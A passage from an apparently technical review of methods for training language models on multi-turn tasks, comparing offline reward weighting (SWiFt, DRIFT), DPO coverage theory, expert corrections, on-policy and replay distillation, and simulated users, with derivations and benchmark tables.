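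Mukherjee and colleagues compared both versions with other ways of using the same recorded conversations, which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 generated. Each conversation had three rounds: the user asks for a solution, encourages the model to think harder, and requests a final answer. The reward was an overall quality score from GPT-4o. The results below are for ARC, a set of school science questions, and MathDial, with the model writing out its reasoning.

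| | ARC accuracy (%) | ARC reward (0–10) | MathDial accuracy (%) | MathDial reward (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.7 | 6.47 | 0.0 | 2.01 |
| Imitation of the best conversations | 69.9 | 6.67 | 4.7 | 2.46 |
| DPO on individual rounds | 64.0 | 5.46 | 14.7 | 1.58 |
| Reward weights | 78.9 | 7.12 | 8.7 | 2.38 |
| SWiFt | 79.9 | 7.19 | 19.3 | 1.88 |

SWiFt had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons across six data sets and came first or second in 10. However, it trained for reward rather than accuracy. With written reasoning, the trained model earned a lower reward on three of the six data sets, including MathDial, than the model it started from.

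Some of the gain in accuracy may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. On ARC, GPT-4o rated the correctness of the starting model's answers at 7.3 out of 10, although the automatic check accepted only 37.7% of them. One of the DPO models had 64.7% accuracy but a lower rating of 6.8. The experiments did not include online training, so they compare ways of using recorded conversations but do not measure what fresh ones would have added.

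### How DRIFT derives its weights

*DRIFT* (Decoupled Rollouts and Importance-Weighted Fine-Tuning) derives a weight for each recorded conversation from the objective of online training. The task is the same as UFO's, with up to five attempts and the same kind of penalty for repeated answers, but a right answer on attempt L earns a reward of 0.9^(L−1). The starting model generates 16 conversations per problem before training begins.

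Let p_ref be the distribution of conversations under the starting model. The aim is to find a distribution p that maximises

average of R under p − β · KL(p, p_ref)

where the constant β sets the cost of moving away from the starting model. As in REFUEL, the solution tilts the starting distribution towards high rewards, but here it covers whole conversations:

p*(conversation) = p_ref(conversation) · exp(R/β) / Z

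Z is the average of exp(R/β) under p_ref. To see why this distribution is the best one, take logarithms, which gives R = β log(p*/p_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for R turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(p, p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best distribution is p* itself.

What remains is to train the model to match p*. Minimising KL(p, p*) directly requires fresh conversations, because the average runs over what the current model produces. DRIFT reverses the order and minimises KL(p*, p), which averages over p* instead. Nobody can sample from p*, but importance weights can make the recorded conversations stand in for it:

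w = p*(conversation) / p_ref(conversation) = exp(R/β) / Z

Minimising KL(p*, p) then amounts to supervised training with each conversation weighted by w. The weight depends only on the reward, so computing it doesn't require a product of ratios.

In an example with β = 0.1, as in DRIFT's experiments, one of four conversations about a problem succeeds at the first attempt and earns 1, while the other three earn 0 (ignoring the repetition penalty). Then exp(R/β) is about 22,026 for the success and 1 for each failure, and the estimate of Z is the average over the four conversations, about 5,507. Dividing by this estimate gives weights of 4.0 for the success and 0.0002 for each failure.

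This weighting is nearly the same as discarding the failures, but it differs from plain filtering in two ways. First, faster successes count for more. A success on the first attempt gets 2.7 times as much weight as one on the second and 31 times as much as one on the fifth. Second, the weights for each problem always add up to its number of conversations, so the only success on a hard problem gets a weight of 4, while successes on a problem the model always solves get about 1 each.

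When all four conversations fail, the same normalisation still makes the model imitate them. Every exp(R/β) is 1, so Z and every weight are also 1, and the four wrong answers get as much total weight as four right ones would. The repetition penalty shifts weight towards conversations with more varied answers, but the total is still 4. Subtracting the mean reward, as SWiFt does, would avoid this because equal rewards would all become zero.

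With 16 conversations per problem, 5.8% of problems had no successful conversation, and about 26% of all conversations failed. Unweighted imitation would therefore place about 26% of its training weight on wrong final answers, compared with roughly 6% for DRIFT and none for plain filtering. Generating more conversations per problem reduced the share of problems with no success, from 11.5% with four conversations to 2.0% with 128, and larger groups generally produced better models.

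### Where the derivation stops being exact

Reversing the KL divergence is harmless only if the model can represent p* exactly, in which case both versions have the same solution. Otherwise the solutions can differ, because KL(p, p*) heavily penalises a model for producing conversations that p* would avoid, while KL(p*, p) penalises it for missing conversations that p* would produce. Under KL(p*, p), a model with too little capacity may spread its probability widely, including over poor responses. *DRIFT* includes a proof that the two divergences nearly agree when p is close enough to p*, but the example it gives is a distance below half the probability of the rarest possible conversation, which is practically zero for long texts.

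The estimate of Z also depends on a small sample, and its error is largest on hard problems. Suppose the starting model solves a problem in 2% of conversations. With the true Z, each failure would have a weight of about 0.002. But there is a 72% chance that all 16 conversations fail, in which case each gets a weight of 1.

Finally, the derivation applies the weight to every response in a conversation, but DRIFT trains only on the last one. The conversation stops at the first right answer, so every earlier answer was wrong. If a problem took five attempts, the exact formula would train the model on four wrong answers with the same large weight as the right one. Training only on the final response did better on MATH500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, but this choice does not follow from the original objective.

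DRIFT's fixed feedback message matters for the theory as well. The tilted distribution p* favours high-reward conversations whether they succeeded because of the model's responses or the other side's replies. With a real student, this gives extra weight to lucky outcomes. For example, one hint might lead the student to guess correctly half the time, earning 1 or 0, while another reliably earns 0.6. The second is better on average, but if both are equally common in the log and β is 0.1, the first gets about 27 times as much total weight, because exp(1/β) is so much larger than exp(0.6/β). Weighting by the reward itself avoids this because good and bad luck average out.

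### Results and limits of DRIFT

The experiments trained models on maths problems and measured how often the models answered correctly within five attempts. The overall averages cover three maths tests and three multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B, maths (%) | Qwen2.5 3B, overall (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, maths (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
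| Unweighted imitation | 46.7 | 54.9 | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| SCoRe | 46.9 | 57.4 | 38.0 | 52.9 |
| UFO | 48.5 | 60.2 | 39.9 | 56.1 |
| DRIFT | 49.5 | 60.5 | 41.2 | 55.6 |

Unweighted imitation uses the same conversations as DRIFT and also trains only the final response, so the 5.6-point gap in both overall averages measures the effect of the weights. It doesn't show that the exponential form matters. The weights act almost like a filter, so the natural control would be to imitate only the successful five-attempt conversations. The nearest baseline, STaR, filters but allows only two attempts. It reached 55.1% for Qwen and 52.5% for Llama.

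DRIFT and UFO are practically tied overall, with each ahead on one model. On maths, DRIFT led by 1.0 and 1.3 points. The maths results are the better guide, because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions by elimination. GPQA, one of the tests, has four options per question, so a model that never repeats a rejected answer is certain to succeed within five attempts. In one chemistry example, the UFO model answered B, A, B, D and then C, with the same explanation each time. Both methods had 200 updates, and longer online training might have changed the order.

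The stronger argument for DRIFT is its running time. Its developers measured total running time on two kinds of GPU, including the time DRIFT spent generating its data. Allowing more attempts per problem added little to the running time of DRIFT or unweighted imitation, but it slowed UFO substantially because UFO had to generate longer conversations throughout training.

Refreshing the data once raised the overall average slightly, from 60.5% to 61.2%. After 100 updates, the developers had the partly trained Qwen model generate new conversations, which they used for the other 100. Switching from DRIFT to UFO halfway did better, beating UFO alone by 2.3 points with the same number of updates. Starting with unweighted imitation instead of DRIFT raised the maths average above UFO's but lowered the general average from 71.8% to 66.6%, so the benefit didn't come only from an offline warm-up.

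DRIFT's developers limit their claims to tasks with a reliable answer checker, fixed feedback and few rounds. Open-ended tutoring has none of these. They also acknowledge that DRIFT can only strengthen behaviour already present in the recorded conversations, so it may miss strategies that online training would discover. Levine and colleagues regard this as a limit no offline algorithm can remove, and they assume in their tutorial that the data contain enough high-reward behaviour.

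### Why offline preference training needs broader coverage

Training on fixed data can go wrong even when the data contain all the good responses, if they contain no information about the bad ones. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove this for preference training on single responses in *The Importance of Online Data*.

Suppose the reference model asks a question half the time and gives a hint half the time, and gives away the answer only once in a million responses. The recorded pairs then compare questions with hints and never include a giveaway. Consider two trained policies:

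| | Question | Hint | Giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Policy B | 30% | 20% | 50% |

DPO compares only the recorded responses with each other. A question is 1.5 times as likely as a hint under both policies, so both policies have the same loss. The developer cannot tell from the data that policy B gives away half the answers.

Online training with a KL penalty samples from the current policy, so it would detect giveaways as soon as they became common. The penalty for them would be large because the reference model almost never produces them. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.02 for policy A and 6.2 for policy B.

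Song and colleagues explain the difference with two coverage conditions. Under global coverage, the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most some constant for every possible policy and response. Under local coverage, this bound need hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. They prove that global coverage is necessary for DPO. In their counterexample, the rewards implied by the DPO policy are almost exactly right for all recorded responses, but the policy can be arbitrarily bad.

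Local coverage is enough for online training because the optimal policy stays close to the reference model. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the optimal policy can earn at most 2R more than the reference model. Its KL penalty can't exceed that gain, or the reference model would score higher, so its KL divergence is at most 2R/β. With either local or global coverage, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to the coverage constant times the square root of the reward error, and the local constant is never larger than the global one.

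"Online" here means only that the responses are new, since the reward model still comes from the fixed preference data. The guarantee also assumes that the reward model gives no extreme scores to unfamiliar responses. Even a policy with a small KL divergence can make a rare response vastly more likely, so the local constant may be large too.

Based on this analysis, Song and colleagues propose a compromise called HyPO. It applies DPO to the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses, which don't need to be scored. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. It still did worse than fully online PPO.

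Another solution uses no fresh responses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, add a term to DPO that rewards the model for keeping the preferred responses likely. In the example, this separates the two policies because a question has a probability of 60% under A and only 30% under B. With this term, the data have to cover only the best policy and a baseline, such as the distribution of preferred responses. Their online version reverses the term's sign to encourage the model to try unfamiliar responses and learn about them. In their experiments, the offline term alone lowered the win rate against GPT-4 from 6.3% to 5.5%, although a version that also handled mislabelled pairs and excessive length reached 7.6%.

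These results all concern one response to one prompt. Over a conversation, coverage ratios multiply as importance weights do, so a ratio of 3 for each response can become about 3.5 billion after 20 rounds. Song and colleagues' tests give weak evidence of a multi-round effect. On MT-Bench, which asks two questions in a row and scores the answers out of 10, DPO lowered Llama 3's score by 0.23 on the first question and 0.48 on the second. HyPO raised the first score by 0.12 and lowered the second by 0.14. Differences this small may be noise.

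## Combining the trained model's own histories with a stronger model's actions

A model trained on a fixed log can learn only from the responses in it, however the developer weights them. If a stronger model is available, the trained model can produce the histories and the stronger one can supply good responses to them. RISE did this for maths problems by attaching better answers to a model's own failed attempts. Software tasks can take 80 rounds, so the developer also has to decide which model acts in each round. Papers on this approach call the model being trained the student and the stronger model the expert or teacher.

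### Switching to an expert partway through a task

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, by Niklas Lauffer and colleagues, trains agents that fix bugs in existing code. Each training example, called an on-policy expert correction, starts with the student and ends with the expert:

1. The developer draws a switching point at random between 0 and 30 rounds, and the student starts the task.
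2. At the switching point, the expert takes over. The software rewrites the history in the expert's own prompt and tool format but doesn't reveal that another model wrote it.
3. The expert works until it submits a fix, and unit tests check the result.
4. The developer discards runs that fail the tests, along with runs that the student finished before the switch.
5. The student trains on the expert's steps only. Its own steps stay in the history but are masked, meaning that they don't count towards the loss.

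One such run involved a bug in yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. It wrongly rejected a list of files to ignore. The student spent 29 rounds rereading the same few source files. The expert then read the rest of one file, noticed that the code accepted only a single string, reproduced the error with a short script and fixed it. An expert working alone would be unlikely to get stuck rereading files for that long, so a log of expert runs would probably contain no example of how to stop.

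In DAgger, the expert also responds to the student's histories, but the task continues with the student's action. The expert's answer is never carried out, so it produces no finished work to test. If the expert instead finishes the task, training can keep only the corrections that led to a working fix. This also takes less compute because, as Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, asking for advice at every round means repeatedly recomputing the expert's internal record of the history, whereas a single switch to the expert requires this only once.

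With this method, DAgger's theoretical guarantee no longer holds. The student's mistakes after round 30 never appear in the data, and after the switch the histories come from the expert's own actions. Discarding failed runs also removes the student's worst mistakes, which even the expert could not repair.

### Measuring drift between student and expert

To check that the histories of student and expert really differ, Lauffer and colleagues ran two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and their expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten software problems. Both students had already learned to imitate this expert. An embedding model turned each history, up to a given round, into a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers then fitted a normal distribution to groups of ten histories from the same round and compared student with expert using the Fréchet distance:

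‖μ_S − μ_E‖² + trace( Σ_S + Σ_E − 2(Σ_S Σ_E)^{1/2} )

The first term is the squared distance between the two averages μ, and the second compares the spreads Σ. The distance fell slightly over the first ten rounds, rose sharply until about round 30, then rose more slowly. The larger student drifted from the expert about as much as the smaller one.

Ten histories are far too few to estimate a spread in 4,096 dimensions, so the absolute values mean little. The researchers therefore also compared groups of expert runs with each other. That distance stayed low throughout, so the growth is not just a result of runs spreading out over time. But an embedding also reflects wording and working style, and a student that reaches a correct fix by a different route drifts as well. The measurement therefore shows that the histories diverge, but not how much this harms the student's performance.

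### Expert runs, student runs and switched runs

The main experiment compared equal numbers of full expert runs, full student runs and switched runs, all of which had passed the unit tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, switched runs gave a relative improvement over expert runs of 14% for the 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The models are old by now, so the scores are useful for comparing the data but not for judging what coding agents can do.

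In absolute terms, 13% is 4.6 points, or 23 more issues solved. The larger student's results were as follows.

| Training data | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 31.2 |
| 2,000 expert runs | 34.4 |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0 |
| 961 switched and 961 expert runs | 39.0 |
| 961 switched and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0 |

If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 3 points, so a gain of 4.6 could be chance. The similar gain for the smaller student makes it more convincing. The comparison also counts runs, not trained steps, which puts switched runs at a disadvantage because the student's part is masked. In the larger student's results, however, switched runs never made up more than half of the data, because early tests showed that a mixture worked better than either kind alone.

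Training on full student runs barely helped the smaller model and severely harmed the larger one, although every run had solved its problem. A run can pass the tests even if some of its steps weren't sensible. An agent can solve some easy problems even after getting stuck in a loop, which fills the training data with near-identical steps. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

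This filter removed only 8.5% of the switched runs for the smaller student and 3.6% for the larger. Without the filter, the larger student's score fell from 40.0% to 36.4%, and the smaller student's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of issues, fell from 17% to 11%, below its 13.3% before training. Masking the student's own steps within switched runs made no difference to the smaller student, but without masking the larger one scored 31.8%, losing almost all the benefit of the expert's steps.

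Repetition can't be the full explanation, because training on full student runs did harm even with the filter. These results also don't show that reinforcement learning on a model's own runs is harmful. Imitating successful runs makes every step in them more likely, including the bad ones, and never makes a step less likely. Reinforcement learning can also use failed runs, and it keeps generating new runs as the model changes.

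If switched runs are useful because of the student's histories, later switches should help more. Lauffer and colleagues split the switched runs into three equal sets and mixed each with the same number of expert runs. The student scored 31.0% with switches in rounds 0 to 6, 32.4% with rounds 7 to 15 and 32.6% with rounds 16 to 30. Scores rose with later switches, as expected, but the highest and lowest differ by only eight issues.

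### A teacher that scores every token

Instead of acting, a stronger model can mark what the student has written. In on-policy distillation, the student carries out the task by itself. The teacher then reads the transcript, and for each token the student wrote, it gives its own probabilities for what should have come next. Training minimises

average over the student's tokens of KL( π_student(·|c), π_teacher(·|c) )

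where c is everything before that token, including the student's own partial response.

Suppose a tutoring model, the student, could begin its response with "Check", which leads to the wrong hint about the number of weeks, or "How", which leads to a useful question. The student gives these words probabilities of 80% and 20%, while the stronger model, the teacher, gives them 10% and 90%. The KL divergence is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.4, and training reduces it by moving probability from "Check" to "How". The student gets feedback on its first word, whereas a reward at the end would give a single number for the whole dialogue. *TurnOPD* (2026) distinguishes this method from offline distillation because the teacher responds to histories the current student has produced, not only to its own demonstrations.

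The method needs the teacher's probability for any token the student might write. Lauffer points out that most commercial services don't provide these probabilities, while expert corrections need only the expert's text.

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on SWE-bench Verified, using two Qwen3 students and a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. They mixed student and teacher actions either by switching once from student to teacher or by picking the acting model at random in each round, choosing the teacher less often over time. In both methods, the teacher also wrote a response in each round for the student to imitate.

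| Training | 4-billion student (%) | 8-billion student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Imitation of teacher runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| One switch from student to teacher | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Random choice in every round | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Random mixing beat distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points even though its histories were less on-policy. Li and colleagues attribute this to early training, when a weak student's runs often fail soon after they start and the teacher is left grading attempts that can no longer succeed. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 20 of 100 test issues with either mixed method and 13 with distillation.

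The same study measured drift more directly, using the KL divergence between student and teacher on the student's own histories. With imitation of teacher runs, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. With the mixed methods, it stayed near 0.10. The late rise is consistent with covariate shift, in which the student keeps fitting the teacher's histories while its behaviour on its own histories gets worse.

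### When the teacher meets unfamiliar histories

A teacher model can face covariate shift too. It rarely makes the student's mistakes, so its training may include few examples of what to do after them. *TCOD* (2026) reports that teachers give lower and lower probabilities to the student's tokens as the number of rounds grows. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) also finds steadily growing disagreement between teacher and student, which longer training doesn't reduce. To address this, *TCOD* starts with short runs and lengthens them, while the second paper's method at first lets the teacher take some of the rounds.

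*Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) reports that on τ²-Bench the teacher's probabilities drop at the student's first wrong action instead of declining gradually. The two findings are compatible because the average over many runs can decline smoothly even if each run changes abruptly. For example, if each run that is still correct has a 10% chance of going wrong in each round, 10% of runs have gone wrong after one round, 41% after five and 65% after ten.

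However, low probabilities do not prove that the teacher is unreliable, because a good teacher should give a low probability to a bad response. The concern is the quality of the responses the teacher would generate instead, which these measurements do not test.

### Replaying the teacher's histories

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, take the histories from the teacher instead. Their method, ReOPD, works as follows:

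1. The teacher carries out tasks, and the developer stores the complete runs, including the replies from tools.
2. For each training example, the developer picks a stored run and cuts it at some round.
3. The current student writes a fresh response to the teacher's history.
4. The teacher scores every token of that response, and the student trains on the scores.
5. Nobody carries out the response, and the next example starts from another stored history.

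The student generates on-policy responses to off-policy histories, as in Gao and colleagues' "last round mixed" condition. It needs no tools during training because the stored histories already contain every tool reply. If the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, the runs from that training can serve as the stored histories, so no more need to be collected. Students trained on these runs averaged 53.7% on maths, compared with 53.4% for students trained on runs collected specially from the finished teacher.

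Liao and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off as a two-sided mismatch. For a given round, let d_S be the history distribution of the current student and ρ the one used in training. Let f(h) be the student's loss at history h measured against an ideal set of next-token probabilities, and g(h) its loss measured against the teacher's. The developer wants a low average of f over d_S but can only compute the average of g over ρ. Adding and subtracting the average of f over ρ splits the difference into two parts:

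[ average of f over d_S − average of f over ρ ] + [ average of (f − g) over ρ ]

The first part compares the same loss on two history distributions. If f never exceeds B in size, this part is at most B times the summed difference between the distributions. The total gap in that round is therefore at most

B · Σ_h |d_S(h) − ρ(h)| + average over ρ of |f(h) − g(h)|

and the gaps add up over the rounds. The first term measures how irrelevant the training histories are to the student, and the second how wrong the teacher is on them. Fully online distillation sets ρ = d_S, which removes the first term but leaves the teacher to judge histories it may never have met. Replaying the teacher's own runs should keep the second term small, but the first grows as student and teacher diverge. Neither choice is always better.

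Like the earlier bounds, this one can be used to explain a trade-off but not to predict its size, because the second term depends on the ideal probabilities, which are unknown.

### Why the schedule favours early rounds

A compromise distribution should stay close to both the student's histories and the teacher's. Minimising a weighted sum of the KL divergences from ρ to each gives

ρ(h) proportional to d_S(h)^γ · d_T(h)^{1−γ}

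where d_T is the teacher's history distribution and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student's side counts. The stored histories come from d_T, so each would need a weight proportional to (d_S/d_T)^γ. The tool replies cancel, leaving a product of student-to-teacher probability ratios over the earlier responses. This is an importance weight again, raised to the power γ, and it is just as noisy.

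ReOPD replaces the product with a rule that depends only on the round. The teacher generated the recorded responses, so the student usually assigns them a lower probability than the teacher did, and most of the ratios are below 1. If the logarithm of the ratio averages −c per round, a typical weight is multiplied by κ = exp(−γc) each round. ReOPD therefore samples round t with a probability proportional to κ^t. At κ = 0.6, the value in the main experiments, the first round of a long run gets 40% of the samples, the first three rounds get 78%, and all the rounds after the tenth get 0.6% combined.

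The derivation doesn't quite lead to this rule. Liao and colleagues scale the exact weights to average 1 within each round, so those weights would emphasise some histories over others in the same round without shifting any training to earlier rounds. The schedule instead treats all histories in a round alike and does little training on late rounds, where few of the teacher's histories resemble the student's. That can work if what the student learns early also helps later, or if most of the important decisions come early.

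### Accuracy by task and by teacher

Liao and colleagues tested ReOPD on maths problems with a Python tool, allowing up to 16 tool calls, and on questions that require searching Wikipedia, allowing up to four. The figures are averages over six maths tests and seven sets of search questions.

| Task | Teacher | Student | Teacher's score (%) | Student before (%) | Online distillation (%) | ReOPD (%) |
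|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B | 55.5 | 45.0 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Maths | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | 49.9 | 45.0 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Maths | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | 62.7 | 45.0 | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| Maths | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 8B | 62.7 | 46.8 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Search | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B | 40.4 | 32.1 | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Search | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | 41.0 | 32.1 | 39.1 | 39.0 |

ReOPD did better than online distillation on maths and equally well on search. Liao and colleagues explain this with the two-sided mismatch. Search runs are short and the teacher stays reliable on the student's histories, so there is little for replay to correct. In maths, the student produces some histories on which the teacher's guidance is worse, and replay avoids those histories.

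They also report that the gains are largest when the gap between teacher and student is wide, but the table doesn't support this. The largest gain, 2.7 points, came with the teacher whose score was closest to the student's, while the widest gap in scores, 17.7 points, brought a gain of 1.4. The theory is about differences in behaviour rather than scores. But the 4-billion-parameter teacher began as the same model as its student, so their behaviour should have been the most similar, and the gain was still 2.1 points.

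Some of the gains are also fragile. About half of the 2.7 points comes from AIME 2024, a test with only 30 problems. When one student learned maths and search together, ReOPD and online distillation scored about the same on both (55.3% and 55.4% on maths, 41.0% each on search). The two methods also differed in two ways in the maths comparison, because online distillation used the student's histories and weighted all rounds equally. Testing online distillation with ReOPD's emphasis on early rounds would show which difference mattered.

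A further experiment supports the idea that a teacher is most reliable on its own histories. Liao and colleagues kept the 8-billion-parameter teacher as the scorer but used other models to generate the stored runs. The student did best with the teacher's own runs and worse with runs from larger or stronger models.

ReOPD's savings in time and computing resources are clearer than its gain in accuracy. It was at least 4 times faster per rollout than online distillation and made no tool calls while the student trained. Online distillation needed 32 parallel Python processes for maths and 80 gigabytes of GPU memory to serve the search index. Even if the developer has to collect the teacher's runs for this purpose, ReOPD is more than twice as fast.

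### Longer tasks and mixed histories

Replaying only the teacher's histories works much less well in long software tasks. In *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter teacher to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student on runs that averaged 85 rounds. They repeated each training run three times.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
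|---|---|
| Starting student | 53.2 |
| Imitation of teacher runs | 54.7 |
| Replay, all rounds equally likely | 53.7 |
| Replay favouring early rounds (ReOPD) | 53.9 |
| Online distillation, all rounds | 56.3 |
| Online distillation, one random round per run | 57.7 |
| CARE-OPD, Hou and colleagues' own method | 59.5 |

The most useful comparison is between uniform replay and online distillation on one random round. Both train on a single fresh response per example with the same loss, and the main difference is whether the teacher or the student produced the history. Using the student's histories instead of the teacher's raised the score by 4.0 points here, 3.2 with an older pair of models and 1.2 on a research task with shorter runs. Favouring early rounds made almost no difference, except that favouring them strongly (κ = 0.5) lowered the score to 52.9%. In an 85-round task, important decisions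 such as checking a fix come late.

CARE-OPD combines replay with the idea behind expert corrections. In one run out of ten, the student starts and the teacher finishes, and only the teacher's rounds can be replayed. After each successful run, the teacher reviews the whole run and picks the 40% of its rounds that later events showed to be important. During training, the developer skips the 10% of the student's responses on which the teacher's probabilities are least decisive.

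Compared with uniform replay, choosing rounds in hindsight added 3.6 points on its own, while choosing a random 40% of rounds added nothing. Student-started runs added 1.4 points and skipping uncertain scores added 0.8, but using both added 3.4. This fits the two-sided mismatch, since student-started runs are more relevant but also harder for the teacher. The teacher was unsure about 35% of responses in the first three rounds after a switch, compared with 26% across all rounds after switches.

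CARE-OPD beat online distillation with fewer on-policy histories. This doesn't mean that on-policy histories are worse, because the online baseline trained on all rounds or on random ones and might also have improved with a better choice of rounds. CARE-OPD took 3.0 hours, including data collection, while the faster online version took 5.5 hours.

*SAPD* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the teacher's side of the mismatch when the stored histories come from another source. The student writes eight responses to the same history, and the method subtracts the average of the teacher's eight scores from each score. If an unfamiliar history makes all the teacher's scores too low by the same amount, the subtraction removes the error. This raised success on WebShop, a simulated online shop, to 53.4%, from 49.0% with ordinary token scoring and the same rules against repetition and bad formatting.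 It added only 0.3 points on search questions.

WebShop gave another example of a stronger teacher producing a weaker student. A teacher trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in 64.8% of tasks, and its student in 53.4%. A teacher trained by imitation succeeded in 59.7%, and its student in 59.4%. The stored histories came from runs similar to those the second teacher had been trained to imitate. But on search questions the stronger teacher produced the better student, so training a teacher on similar histories does not always determine which student is better.

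### How much depends on tuning

Some of the advantage of fresh responses over plain imitation may come from how carefully each method was tuned. Liao and colleagues' student scored 57.2% on maths when trained using ReOPD with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, and 46.1% after imitating the same teacher's runs. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* that several such comparisons, including this one, don't report how the imitation baseline was tuned. In their own experiments, changing only the learning rate shifted the result of imitation by up to 11.3 points, about the size of the gap in Liao and colleagues' results.

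Xie and colleagues tuned each method separately and trained on the teachers' successful runs. Imitation, replay with fresh responses and fully online distillation then reached nearly the same accuracy on the target tasks. Online distillation used 14.8 times as many GPU-hours as imitation in one setting and 23.1 times as many in another, where every task required live interaction. The teachers started from the same model as the student, so the mismatch was probably small on both sides. With larger teachers, online distillation passed on a smaller share of the teacher's advantage. Imitation still passed on most of it but did more damage to the student's other skills.

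That damage was already visible with the original teachers. In the first setting, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student lost an average of 3.0 points on tasks outside the training data after imitation, 0.6 after replay and 0.8 after online distillation. In the second setting, it lost 2.0 points after imitation but gained 0.2 after replay and 0.6 after online distillation. Writing its own responses seems to have protected the student's other skills, and it made little difference whether the histories were its own or the teacher's.

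## Who supplies the other side's replies: recorded users, simulated users and other models

When the other side is a person, a developer who changes the model's responses also needs a new source of replies. For example, a recorded tutoring session doesn't contain the student's answer to a question that the original tutor never asked. When the other side is a coding tool, the developer can run whatever command the model tries and use the output as the reply.

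### When a recorded reply no longer fits

In the runner example, the recorded tutor asks how often she runs each week, and the student answers "twice". If the model in training instead asks the student to draw a calendar, "twice" is no longer a sensible reply. The developer can end the training example before the reply, have a simulator write a new reply, or keep the recorded one anyway, as Gao and colleagues did with their fixed user questions.

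Importance weights can't repair a reply that follows the wrong response. The probabilities of the user's replies cancel only while each reply follows the response it was written for. If the developer replaces the response y with y′ and keeps the recorded reply x, the weight needs an extra factor:

T(x | s, y′) / T(x | s, y)

Nobody knows how likely this student was to say "twice" after a request to draw a calendar, but the probability must be close to zero.

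A recorded reply stays the same whether the model's new response is excellent or confusing, so training can't reward a question for drawing out useful information. A simulator's reply depends on the new response, which makes that reward possible, but it may not reply as a real student would.

### How a simulator's errors add up

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the damage in their Theorem 3.2. It keeps the policy π fixed and compares its expected return with real users, J_real, to its expected return with simulated ones, J_sim. The simulator's error in round i is

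δ_i = average over real histories s and responses y of Σ_x |T_real(x|s,y) − T_sim(x|s,y)|

where the sum runs over every possible reply x. The theorem states that

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max · Σ_{i=0}^{H−1} (H − i) δ_i

This bound has the same form as the one for two policies, and the same proof works with the two sides swapped. Both conversations start from the same message, and only the users' replies add to the mismatch, by at most δ_i per round.

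The user's last reply comes after the model's last response, so it matters only if the reward depends on it. If the reward doesn't, each weight falls from H − i to H − i − 1. A simulator that also writes the opening message breaks the assumption of a common start, and the difference can affect all H rounds.

The error δ_i is an average over the current model's conversations with real users, so it can change during training even if the simulator doesn't. A simulator may predict users' replies well on logged histories but badly on the histories that a newly trained model creates.

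The theorem covers a policy chosen in advance, but training searches for the policy with the highest simulated return, which favours policies whose simulated return is too high. Suppose real and simulated return differ by at most G, both for the trained policy and for the policy that is best with real users. The trained policy's real return can then be up to 2G below the best policy's, because the simulated return may be G too high for the trained policy and G too low for the best one.

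### Recorded histories, an untuned simulator and a tuned one

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with GRPO. The first used fresh responses to recorded histories. The second used full conversations with a simulated user, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model prompted to play that role. The third also used full conversations, but with a simulator first tuned to imitate the user's side of existing conversations. The two tasks were helping a simulated student with difficult maths problems (MATH-Chat) and editing a document from incomplete instructions. The results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

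| Training | MATH-Chat accuracy (%) | Document similarity (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Recorded histories | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Untuned simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Tuned simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

On editing, the model trained with the untuned simulator scored 7.7 points lower than the one trained on recorded histories and 6.1 points lower than the starting model. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that interactive training consistently outperforms training on recorded histories. The simulator-trained model also had the longest conversations, at about 4,000 tokens, compared with 2,470 for the starting model.

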